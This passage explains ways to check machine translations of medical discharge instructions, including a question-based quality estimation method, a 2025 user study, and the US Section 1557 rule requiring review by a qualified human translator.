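Ki and colleagues developed the method on COVID-19 texts to which they had deliberately added translation errors, then tested it on naturally occurring errors in biomedical translations. Its results matched human ratings more closely than those of the other quality estimation methods they tested, and it led to more accurate decisions about which translations to accept.

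In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), people who didn't know the target language decided whether to share a machine translation, first without help and then with it. Back-translations and question tables both improved their decisions, and the tables generally helped most. Highlighting suspected errors did not significantly help, perhaps because people couldn't understand the highlighted words.

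Because the second set of answers comes from a back-translation, the method can miss the same errors that back-translation misses. For example, the question "When should the patient call?" would get the answer "if they feel blue" from both texts. It can also miss any fact that the LLM didn't ask about. A hospital could reduce that risk by always including questions about dose, frequency, duration, allergies and warning signs.

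### The US rule on human review

In the United States, these aids can't replace a qualified translator for important medical documents. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in federally funded healthcare, and the government's 2024 regulation under it covers machine translation. A qualified human translator must review the output in any of three situations, which Martos and colleagues described as current law in September 2025:

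- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, technical or nonliteral language
- the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care

Discharge instructions will usually meet at least one of these conditions. An English-speaking doctor who approves a Spanish translation by carefully comparing a back-translation with the original would still not satisfy the rule, because the doctor can't judge the Spanish.

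The rule assigns the review to the right people but can't guarantee its quality. A translator who corrects machine output faces the same kind of fluent, plausible errors as a doctor who corrects an AI summary. Professional translators also make mistakes when they translate without machine output, as the Seattle comparison showed. Martos and colleagues expect reviewers to need less time as the software improves. That is probably true on average, but if errors become rare, reviewers may be less likely to notice those that remain.

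Waiting for a translator also takes too long for a family leaving an emergency department at night. Martos and colleagues report that professional translation of written material takes 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases and more often several days. A hospital that follows the rule therefore needs translators available to review urgent instructions, or an interpreter who can go through the English instructions aloud before the family leaves.
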